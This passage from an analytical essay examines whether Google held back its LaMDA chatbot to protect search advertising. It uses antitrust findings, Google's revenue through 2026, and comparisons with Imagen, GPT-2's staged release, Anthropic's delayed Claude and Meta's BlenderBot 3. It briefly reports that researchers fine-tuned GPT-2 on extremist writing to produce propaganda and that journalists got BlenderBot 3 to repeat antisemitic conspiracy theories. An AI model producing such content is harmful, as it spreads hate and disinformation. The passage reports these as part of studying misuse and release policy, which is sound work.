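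Finding 112 also rests on the assumption that the earlier launch was an improvement. Competition did give the public a new product sooner, but some of Google's own testers and reviewers had thought Bard was not ready. If they were right, competition sped up the release more than it improved quality, at least at first.

### What a worse search engine would cost Google

Another of Mehta's findings (134) concerns the pressure on Google to improve. In 2020 Google ran an experiment to learn how its revenue would change if its search results became noticeably worse. A marked drop in quality came with a fall in revenue of only 0.66 to 0.99 per cent.

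For a search business of $160 billion a year, Kahn's 2023 figure, this would be a loss of roughly $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. Google was paying more than ten times as much to be the default search engine. The department said that these payments exceeded all of Google's other search expenses combined. A company with these figures has a much stronger reason to protect its position on people's phones than to improve its results.

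The experiment is limited evidence about the chatbot because it measured the effect of making an existing product worse rather than of failing to launch a new one. It also took place in 2020, when dissatisfied users could switch to Bing or DuckDuckGo but not to ChatGPT, so it could not show how many would leave for a new kind of product. Revenue is an imperfect measure of dissatisfaction, because people who get poor results may search again and see more advertisements.

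Even so, the finding helps to explain how Google could wait. If a visibly worse search engine would have cost it less than 1 per cent of revenue, doing without a chatbot must have seemed to carry almost no financial risk. A manager who worried about toxic answers or about search advertising could say no with little loss to the company. Weak competition makes every kind of caution easier, including the responsible kind, so we cannot tell from the experiment which kind Google was exercising.

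### How chatbots changed the case

In September 2025, Mehta ruled on what Google should do about its violations. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had testified that it posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing described it as an emerging competitor to them. Tens of millions of people were by then using chatbots to find information they had previously looked for with a search engine, though Mehta thought chatbots were not yet close to replacing search.

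The absence of such testimony in 2023 weakens the case that Google had kept LaMDA private because it foresaw what chatbots would do to search. Google's witnesses had a reason to call chatbots a threat, since a company with serious rivals looks less like a monopolist, but doing so would also have supported the department's account of the delay. Microsoft's executives, who also testified, had less reason to play down a product in which they had invested heavily. If these witnesses did not expect chatbots to threaten search soon, Google's managers may not have expected it in 2021 either. They could still have worried about a more distant threat, or about smaller losses of advertising revenue.

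Mehta wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. He barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The judgment was to last six years. Google did not have to sell Chrome, and it could keep paying other companies to carry its products on their devices as long as the deals were not exclusive. Google had argued that competition in AI was already fierce and that further restrictions would unfairly hold it back. Mehta admitted some discomfort at having to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he called "not exactly a judge's forte".

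The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, wrote after the 2024 decision that Google would have strong arguments on appeal, including that Mehta had not fully considered competition from generative AI. This is a better objection to his definition of the market than to his finding on Bard, since Google's hurried response to Microsoft suggests that the competition was real. The government, by contrast, argues that Mehta did too little. Enforcers have asked the appeals court to uphold his finding of monopoly but reverse his decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban on such payments, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban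 Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Google wants the whole verdict overturned. Its central argument, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), is that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear oral arguments as soon as 9 December. They are still disputing in Mehta's court how to carry out his order. Google says the enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

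The appeals court could rule that Google's default contracts were legal and still leave in place Mehta's finding that competition from Microsoft hastened Bard's launch. American appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves, but they normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong.

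## What AI answers did to Google's search business

Judge Mehta left open whether Google had kept LaMDA private to protect its advertising. Google has since shown AI-written answers to more than two billion people and reported its search revenue every quarter, so we can at least check whether it would have been reasonable to fear that AI answers would hurt its advertising.

### The fear in figures

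In 2022 and 2023, the fear was that AI answers would hurt Google's search business, because someone who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on anything, including an advertisement, and because a language model costs more to run than an ordinary search. Microsoft had much less to worry about. Its search engine, Bing, had never held more than 3 per cent of the market, according to Kahn, so a product that damaged search advertising in general would mostly damage Google's.

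A rough calculation shows how much was at stake. Google's search advertising brought in over $162 billion in 2022. Kahn put its traffic at 8.5 billion searches a day, or about 3.1 trillion a year, which gives revenue of 5.2 cents per search. (This is slightly too high, because the same line in Alphabet's accounts includes advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.)

Estimates of how much AI answers would add to Google's running costs varied widely. Reuters reported in February 2023 that analysts at Morgan Stanley put the cost of an ordinary search at about a fifth of a cent. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. These figures imply an extra 1.8 cents per answer. Morgan Stanley projected a smaller increase of $6 billion a year if AI wrote 50-word answers to half of all searches,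 or about 0.4 cents per answer.

Suppose that AI had answered half of Google's searches in 2022. The effect on yearly profit depends on what else one assumes:

| Assumption about those searches | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Each costs 0.4 cents more to answer | $6 billion |
| Each costs 1.8 cents more to answer | $28 billion |
| They earn 10 per cent less from advertising | $8 billion |
| They earn 50 per cent less from advertising | $41 billion |

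These estimates don't reflect today's costs, but they help show what a manager might have feared at the time. Even at the higher cost, an average search would still have earned more than it cost to answer, before Google's other expenses. Engineers could also expect to lower that cost, and a 90% cut would reduce the $28 billion to less than $3 billion. But they could not bring back advertisers whose customers had stopped clicking on ads, so the assumption about advertising matters most in the long run.

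Revenue per search also varies widely around the average of 5.2 cents. Many searches show no advertisements, because nobody expects to sell anything to the person searching. If one search in five carried them (an invented figure), those searches would earn about 26 cents each on average. Google would then lose about $260,000 if a chatbot took over a million searches with advertisements, but nothing if it took over a million questions about the height of Mount Everest, assuming those showed none.

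This counts against the view that fear for advertising revenue explains the whole delay. Google could have started by putting AI answers only on searches that earned nothing, and paid only for the computing. But people who get used to asking a chatbot about mountains may go on to ask it about car insurance, and Google cannot choose which questions people bring to a stand-alone chatbot.

### Putting answers into Search

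Google's first attempt at AI answers in search was the Search Generative Experience, which it showed at its annual conference in May 2023. The feature put a summary written by a language model on the results page, with links to websites that supported it, and let people ask follow-up questions. Pichai barely mentioned search in his speech and left the demonstration to Cathy Edwards, a vice president.

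The product had obvious faults. Kahn reports that people waited several seconds for a summary, while ordinary results appeared instantly, and that some caught it copying sentences from websites without linking to them. Pichai told Bloomberg that a parent who asks about a child's Tylenol dose must not get a wrong answer. The risk of such errors was a real reason for caution, and a stronger one for a search engine than for a chatbot labelled as an experiment.

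Google had not worked out how to make money from these answers either. Elizabeth Reid, who ran the project, said in 2023 that her team was still experimenting with where to put advertisements on the page. It was also considering "native" advertisements inside the summary, though Google would have had to make clear which parts were paid for, and more "exits", or places to click through to other sites. Reid's remarks are some of the best evidence that Google was uncertain about the revenue, because she made them before anyone knew the outcome.

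The feature became AI Overviews, which Google launched in May 2024. An AI Overview is a summary placed above the ordinary results, so the links and many of the advertisements stay on the page. Pichai said on the *All-In* podcast that AI Overviews had more than 1.5 billion users in over 150 countries by May 2025 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He also said that searches with AI Overviews earned about the same from advertising as searches without them. If that is right, Google added an answer to the page without losing revenue, which many people had doubted it could do.

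AI Mode goes further by replacing the results page with a conversation, much as a chatbot does. Google opened it to all American users in May 2025 and expanded it worldwide that October. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, by May 2026 AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users and AI Overviews more than 2.5 billion. In July Pichai told investors that Google had joined the two into "one seamless Search experience".

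The fear about running costs faded first. In the podcast interview, Pichai said that the cost of serving a query had fallen dramatically within eighteen months, and that speed was now more of a constraint than cost. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that the cost of core AI responses had fallen by a further 30 per cent or more since the company moved them to its Gemini 3 model. Three months later, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch. He did not give a figure in cents, so outsiders cannot compare these costs with the 2023 estimates. Google's total spending on answers may also have risen, because it now generates many more of them.

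### Search revenue up to the third quarter of 2026

If AI answers had destroyed the demand for search advertising, Google's search revenue should have fallen. It has grown in every quarter since AI Mode went worldwide:

| Quarter | Growth in search revenue on a year earlier | What was happening to AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 15% | 75 million people used it daily |
| October–December 2025 | 17% | Google expanded it worldwide |
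| January–March 2026 | 19% | Responses became cheaper to produce |
| April–June 2026 | 17% | It passed 1 billion monthly users |
| July–September 2026 | 12% | Google said its searches earned less |

The first figure comes from Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and the second from Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*. The last comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which reports search revenue of $63.35 billion for the quarter, about 56 per cent above the quarterly average for 2022.

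In the most recent quarter, Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but revenue growth slowed for the second quarter running. One reason Google gave, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026), was what Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, called the "lower monetization we're seeing in AI mode". Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent on the next day of trading, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). The fall wiped out about $482 billion in market value.

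Investors had other concerns that day. Alphabet's net income had dropped by 24 per cent, mostly because of losses on its investments in other companies, and its quarterly filing listed more than $1 trillion in future commitments, largely for chips, data centres and energy. The share price is therefore a poor measure of what AI Mode costs Google. Schindler's admission is harder to dismiss, because Google had a strong incentive to tell investors that its AI products earned as much as the old ones, as Pichai had said of AI Overviews.

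The revenue loss seems to depend on how much of the old search page Google replaces, which is consistent with the original fear. This would explain the different results for AI Overviews, which leave most of the page in place, and AI Mode, which removes it. But the evidence is one quarter of slower growth and a brief explanation from the company.

Whether AI Mode lowers total revenue also depends on how many of its searches are new. Suppose AI Mode displaces d ordinary searches and adds n searches that people would not otherwise have made, and each AI Mode search earns a fraction f of what an ordinary search earns. Revenue stays the same when (d + n) × f = d, or n = d(1 − f)/f. If an AI Mode search earns half as much as an ordinary one, Google needs one new search for each one displaced, and if it earns 80 per cent as much, Google needs one for every four displaced.

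Google argued in 2025 that AI features were adding searches rather than replacing them (Search Engine Journal, *Google Q3 Report*). Pichai made the same claim about AI Mode in July 2026 but gave no figure for d, n or f. The number of searches is also harder to interpret now that people hold conversations with AI Mode. If Google counts every follow-up question as a search, the total can rise without anybody looking for more information. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, concludes that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue.

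### Clicks, and who loses them

The original fear was about clicks, which Alphabet reports separately. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked on advertisements in Google's own products 8 per cent more often in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The average price of a click rose by 4 per cent. Multiplying the two (1.08 × 1.04) gives growth of about 12 per cent, which matches the growth in search revenue.

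Over the first nine months of the year, clicks on advertisements had risen by 11 per cent and their price by the same 4 per cent. Revenue growth therefore slowed because clicks grew more slowly. This fits the fear that AI answers would hurt search better than total revenue does, although clicks are still increasing. If the number of searches grew by more than 8 per cent, each search now produces fewer clicks on advertisements than it did a year ago. Google did not publish how fast searches grew, so nobody outside the company can check.

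Some advertisers are moving money away from Google. Marshall Evans, who buys search advertising for small businesses, told the *New York Times* that he had cut one client's monthly spending from $2,000 to $500 within a year and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) presents this as an example of a wider retreat. But this is one client, and the rise in total clicks suggests other advertisers have more than made up for such losses so far.

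Landymore also points out that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This happened because Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, doubled its revenue to $30.71 billion in the same quarter. If Cloud had not grown, search would still have provided about 57 per cent of the total.

AI has also given Google more places to show advertisements, a gain that people worried about its search business in 2022 had not taken into account. Schindler said in 2025 that AI Max, a tool that uses AI to match advertisements with searches, had made available billions of searches that advertisers had not been reaching. According to AdExchanger, some of these searches would previously have shown no advertisements.

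Websites are in a weaker position than Google. A publisher needs people to visit its pages to see its advertisements and buy subscriptions, but Google can sell an advertisement next to a summary of the publisher's article even if nobody visits the page. In 2023, news publishers were already complaining that Google used their work without payment to build a product that kept readers away from them, and several large ones were asking for millions of dollars a year. Two years later, AdExchanger noted that publishers were still furious about lost traffic and that the subject did not come up on Google's earnings call.

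Google says it sends websites "billions of clicks" every week through AI features in Search. Without knowing how many clicks websites got before, we cannot tell whether this is a gain or a loss. Google was handling about 60 billion searches a week in 2023, so a few billion clicks could be either.

Google's advertising network, which places advertisements on other companies' websites and apps, provides some indirect evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of advertisements shown fell by 14 per cent while the price of each rose by 14 per cent, so total revenue barely changed. But AdMob, which serves apps, grew while AdSense, which serves websites, shrank, as we would expect if fewer people were visiting websites. The figures do not show how much of the decline came from AI answers.

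Arrow's replacement effect counts only the profit that an incumbent takes from itself. When an AI summary takes a visit from a newspaper but leaves an advertisement on Google's page, the newspaper's loss gives Google no reason to hesitate. Google's exposure to cannibalisation was therefore smaller than the total damage to the web would suggest. Google could also have cited this harm to others as a reason for waiting, but when Hennessy, Brin and Pichai explained the delay, they talked about toxic or foolish answers.

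### Have users left for chatbots?

In an early survey of 650 people in the United States, conducted by Bloomberg Intelligence in May 2023, 60 per cent of those aged 16 to 34 said they preferred asking ChatGPT questions to using Google. Google's share of the search-engine market rose slightly around the same time, to 93.1 per cent. Both can be true because market share compares Google with other search engines, such as Bing, and does not count people who use a chatbot instead.

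In March 2025, ChatGPT had 600 million monthly users and Google's Gemini app had 350 million, according to figures disclosed in court that year. Gemini had reached 1 billion by October 2026. Judge Mehta found that some chatbot use replaced searches.

Even so, the total number of Google searches has reached a record high. People seem to be asking more questions overall, including some they would never have typed into a search box. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. Google might have had even more searches without ChatGPT, or it may be losing valuable searches and gaining worthless ones. The growth in paid clicks makes the second possibility less likely, at least as a complete explanation.

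### Pichai's reply and his critics

David Friedberg interviewed Pichai for the podcast in May 2025 and asked whether he had read *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Pichai thought he had not, but he knew the idea well. "I think the dilemma only exists if you treat it as a dilemma," he said. In his view, a company facing a big change in technology has to embrace it as fully as it can, and he did not think AI's gains elsewhere came at the expense of search.

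He supported this with two examples. People had worried that phone screens had too little room for advertisements, but the move to mobile went well. When TikTok became popular, YouTube introduced its own short videos because users wanted them, even though they at first earned much less than long ones. YouTube later worked out how to earn more from them.

The YouTube example is a good precedent for AI Mode, and it gives Google a reason to accept lower revenue for a while. It is weaker evidence that Google never faced a dilemma. YouTube was responding to a competitor that had already taken off, as Google was when it released Bard. In 2021 no entrant had a popular chatbot, so Google could still carry on as before. Pichai's advice to lean in fits what Google did after November 2022, but not what it did with LaMDA.

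A year later, Sunil Sharan, a technology and energy strategist, argued in *How Sam Altman fooled Sundar Pichai* (2026) that Google had pushed too far into AI. He says that Pichai panicked after ChatGPT and let OpenAI dictate Google's plans, and that Google is now spending billions on summaries at the top of its results that teach the public to stop clicking on links. Sharan thinks the company is trapped, because its advertising business will suffer if it continues and Wall Street will punish it if it turns back.

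Schindler's admission five months later gave this argument some support. But Sharan wrote just after a quarter in which search revenue had risen by 19 per cent, and even the disappointing quarter brought in nearly $7 billion more than the same period a year earlier. AI Mode may be cannibalising ordinary Search without reducing their combined revenue. His broader claim, that AI has no large market willing to pay for it, looks even weaker after Cloud doubled its revenue. His article also warns about what Google did after ChatGPT. If he is right about the damage, Google's earlier caution was good business. That would be odd support for the innovator's dilemma, because Christensen's incumbents lose by waiting.

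Some people suspect that Google is still protecting its old search product. That suspicion revived two days after the October results, when a user named Len Raleigh posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without its AI Mode button. Several websites presented this as a test, and one linked it to the fall in the share price. Rijo traced the story to that one post. Raleigh still had AI Mode on his other machines, the journalist who first reported the change could not reproduce it, and Google had been moving the button around for more than a year. In the same week, Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries, which suggests that it was not trying to bury the product.

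In September 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on Google's AI products, posted that AI Mode would become the default way to search. Two days later he said he had not meant that it would replace the main version of Search. The first post may just have been careless. It would also make sense for Google to move slowly on this decision, because AI Mode earns less per search and making it the default would use it for many more searches.

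Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, offered an explanation between these two readings. He told the *New York Times* that Google was trying to turn an excellent business into a different one without the same advantages, and that this was harder than its managers had expected. On this view, Google has accepted a less profitable product because otherwise another company would sell it, and has neither panicked nor held back.

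### Disruptive or sustaining?

ChatGPT met some of Christensen's conditions for a disruptive product in 2022. As a search engine, it was poor because it had no internet access, gave no links and made things up. Many of its first uses were tasks a search engine could not do, such as writing code, poems and school essays. These uses look like a new market, as desktop computers were for small disk drives.

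But the theory also requires mainstream customers to have little use for the product at first, just as minicomputer makers had little use for the smaller drives. Google's users wanted ChatGPT almost immediately, and within six months some preferred its answers for ordinary questions. Google also put the new technology into its main product and offered it to everyone, whereas the makers of 14-inch drives had retreated to their most profitable customers.

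Google has two sets of customers, searchers who pay nothing and advertisers who pay and want clicks. A direct answer was a sustaining innovation for searchers, because it improved something they already used Google for. But a conversation was a worse product for advertisers than a page of results, because it had less room for advertisements. If Google was captive to its best customers in Christensen's sense, those customers were the advertisers.

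Christensen also thought that small new markets don't interest large companies because they can't make a visible difference to growth, and this part of his argument does fit Google. A former Google employee told Kahn that managers expected new ideas to have such a large effect that hardly any qualified. Another blamed red tape, and Praveen Seshadri, who had sold his start-up to Google, wrote that the steady growth of advertising had hidden the company's other failings. All three had left Google, but their complaints describe a plausible way for a company to overlook a chatbot without anyone deciding to protect search revenue.

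On the evidence up to late 2026, AI answers inside Search are best described as a sustaining innovation that Google was late to use. Google owned the technology, its users wanted it, and Google earned more after adopting it. Stand-alone chatbots began more like a disruption, but they have not displaced search, and Google now runs one of the largest. A defender of Christensen could reply, as Christensen did about US Steel, that disruption is a process, and that AI Mode's lower earnings per search are an early stage of it. That could turn out to be true, but it would count against this view if AI Mode came to earn as much per search as the old results page while Google kept its users.

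The commercial reason for delay remains even if the technology is sustaining, because Arrow's replacement effect applies whether or not a product is disruptive. AI Mode seems to replace some of Google's existing profit, while Pichai says AI Overviews do not.

### Why success later does not settle the question

Google may have held LaMDA back for commercial reasons, even though its revenue went on to rise for four years. In 2021 its managers could not have known that this would happen, because they did not know how fast running costs would fall or whether advertisements would work beside an AI answer. The second question was still open in July 2023.

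A fear can also be reasonable even when the good outcome is more likely. Suppose, in an invented example, that a manager in 2021 saw a three-in-four chance that a chatbot would raise profits by 10 per cent and a one-in-four chance that it would cut them by 40 per cent. The expected change is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 per cent, so the manager would wait. If a competitor then launched and waiting would reduce profits by 15 per cent, the manager would go ahead, because the expected loss from launching is smaller. There would still be a three-in-four chance that the launch raised profits.

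We can't tell from Google's revenue since 2023 what the company gave up or avoided by waiting, because ChatGPT was already available. We would have to compare a launch of LaMDA in 2021 with no launch by anybody, which we can't observe. Google might have earned more by going first, or it might have taught users to expect answers without clicking on links several years before it knew how to sell advertisements beside those answers.

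The same caution applies to the bad news of October 2026. Lower earnings from AI Mode make a fear of cannibalisation look well founded, but they are not evidence that Google's managers felt it in 2021. That requires evidence from the time, such as the accounts of employees who told the *Wall Street Journal* that executives had worried about the advertising business. However, no witness at the 2023 trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search, and Krawczyk blamed unreliable answers for keeping LaMDA out of Google Assistant.

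## Releases that threatened no existing business

Between 2019 and 2022 Google withheld two image generators, and OpenAI and Anthropic withheld language models, although none of these products threatened much existing profit. These decisions fit poorly with the idea that Google kept LaMDA private to protect its search advertising. If that were the reason, we would expect Google to have been freer with products that did not compete with search, and companies without a search engine to have released their models sooner. Meta, a large incumbent in social media, did release its chatbots, but took one of them down within days.

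These cases can show that companies delay releases for reasons other than cannibalisation. Cannibalisation may still have played a part in Google's decisions about LaMDA, since a company may have an additional reason to hold back a chatbot that does not apply to an image generator.

### Google's image generators

Imagen, which Google researchers announced in May 2022, turns a written description into a picture. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred its pictures to those of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Raters also compared Imagen's pictures with original photographs and picked Imagen's as the more realistic about 39 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they could not tell the two apart. For pictures without people, the figure rose to about 44 per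 cent.

Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. One reason Saharia and colleagues gave was that people could use such a tool to harass others or spread false information. Another was that some of the training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in that collection. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

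A month later, Google researchers introduced Parti, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes word by word. They withheld the model, code and data for similar reasons. According to *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), they had filtered pornography and similar material out of their main training data, but later added LAION-400M because it improved the pictures. Parti produced some unsuitable images. The researchers also worried about convincing fake photographs of people, so their examples often showed animals instead, such as a kangaroo in an orange hoodie in front of the Sydney Opera House.

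An image generator is little use for most of the questions people bring to a search engine, so Google had very little advertising revenue to protect. It still held both models back, months before ChatGPT's release, when it did not yet have to explain why it was late. This is good evidence that Google's caution extended beyond its main source of profit. The projects also shared some staff. Saharia and colleagues thanked Kathy Meier-Hellstern, a co-author of the LaMDA paper, for help with responsible AI practices.

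Google's decision to withhold Imagen is weaker evidence that it was mainly afraid of harming the public. A racist picture hurts the people it shows and embarrasses the company that made the model, so concern for its reputation could have led Google to the same decision. Google could also have opened Imagen to a small group of outsiders. OpenAI already had a public version of DALL-E 2, and Saharia and colleagues recognised that outside testing would be valuable. They also had not set out to build a product. They described applications for users as largely outside the scope of their work, and they trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, which a team preparing for a launch would have had good reason to leave out.

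That November, Google announced a small release of Imagen through AI Test Kitchen, the app it had built around LaMDA. Users could design a city or a cartoon monster, neither of which required pictures of people. The researchers were right to worry about such pictures. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people after it showed German soldiers of the Nazi era as people of colour. The error was roughly the opposite of Imagen's bias towards lighter skin, and looks like an overcorrection.

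### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had no product to protect when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and online abuse. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* called this the first known case of a major lab citing safety to keep AI work secret. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to give the field time to discuss the risks.

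In May OpenAI adopted a staged release and published the larger versions one at a time:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It feared that people would misuse the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
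| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. The researchers found some discussion of how to misuse the model, which they attributed to press coverage of the launch and which had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little understanding of the technology, and only a few announced explicit plans. The researchers found no sign on public forums that anyone had carried out such a plan.

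This was reassuring about amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, who often discuss their plans openly. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it revealed very little about highly skilled groups, such as those working for governments. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. They also thought the model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages, which may be the simplest reason so few people misused it.

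Outside researchers tested how GPT-2 could be deliberately misused. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A staged release should work this way, with evidence about one version informing the decision on the next.

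OpenAI also built a program that identified GPT-2's writing with about 95 per cent accuracy, but most of the text such a program flags can still be human-written if GPT-2's writing is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a website receives a million posts, that GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of them, and that the program classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 950 of GPT-2's posts and 5 per cent of the other 999,000, or 49,950, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, people would have written half of the flagged posts. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least that accurate.

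Many researchers thought OpenAI's real motive was publicity. François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. The researcher Matt Gardner, quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, complained that journalists had seen the large model but, as far as he knew, no researchers had. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

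OpenAI got attention, and its announcement ended by telling readers that it was hiring. A lab with no product can still benefit from fame when it needs staff and investors. But publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the next nine months, when OpenAI monitored forums, recruited four research institutions to study the model, and finally released the full version. A company that only wanted headlines had no need to do these things. The last stage does look more like a demonstration than a precaution, since others had released larger models since August and OpenAI said it was keeping to its plan to provide a test case.

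People who took part still disagree about whether the caution was excessive. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Miles Brundage, a former employee who had worked on the release, objected that OpenAI had released the model in steps, sharing lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. He feared that the company was preparing to dismiss any concern that lacked overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Jack Clark, another former employee involved in the release, compared such warnings to the predictions of traders who foresee what will happen but not when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's essay and adds that a similar model by then cost about $20 to train.

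OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 shows that a lab may hold back a model even when it has no profit to protect. But OpenAI had a stronger reason for care than Google had with LaMDA, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, whereas Google could have switched off a public demo at any time. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because it was not trying to sell GPT-2.

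### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. The company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. In a passage of *Core views on AI safety* (2023) about not wanting to speed up progress in AI capabilities, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

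Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei suspected that he had been right to delay but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In a podcast interview quoted by NDTV, he called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He thought the world had probably gained a few months in return.

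Anthropic was an entrant with no existing profits to protect, so its delay is better evidence of sincere concern than the same delay would be at Google. Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. Likewise, each AI lab gains by releasing first, but all may lose if everybody rushes.

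On that reasoning, a lab that cared only about profit would have released Claude in 2022, while its rivals were still waiting, but Anthropic did not. Its decision to launch in March 2023 is weaker evidence about its motives, because a rival had already released a chatbot. Google opened Bard to the public in the same month. Google had a vast search business and Anthropic had no established product, yet both held a chatbot back and then released it within four months of ChatGPT. This pattern is therefore not enough to identify an innovator's dilemma.

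There is reason for caution about Anthropic's account, because all of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's release and the company benefits from the story. Perrigo notes that many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and Clark told him that the company was betting that safer technology would make more money. Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But the company had only about 50 employees in 2022, and it is doubtful that it had the staff or computing power to serve the general public, so it may have given up less than ChatGPT's later success suggests.

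It is also unclear how much the restraint achieved. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, according to Reuters reporting carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot reached Sam Altman, who told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If Reuters's sources are right, the rumours brought its release forward by three or four months.

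This is consistent with Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months, because he was comparing actual events to a hypothetical launch of Claude in the summer of 2022. The race may still have started sooner than it would have if Anthropic had never built a chatbot. A company that wants to avoid a race can apparently contribute to one just by having a good model that its rivals hear about.

Others doubted the company's reasons for ending the delay. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the company's statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, thought Claude had been ahead of the best public models when it came out, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to avoid a race. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, another commenter recalled that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency firm and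 Anthropic's biggest funder until then, and a month before Google invested. Anthropic may well have needed the money. But FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so the dates fit both explanations.

### Meta's two public demos

Meta made its money from social media advertising, which chatbots did not directly threaten, but it had a well-known brand to protect. If concern for reputation were enough to keep a large company from releasing a chatbot, Meta would probably have waited too.

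Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, internet access and a long-term memory. Meta published the model and its code, and let the public talk to the chatbot on a web page. The researchers wanted it to keep learning from these conversations, which they also planned to publish. Journalists soon got it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to criticise Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but Meta left it online.

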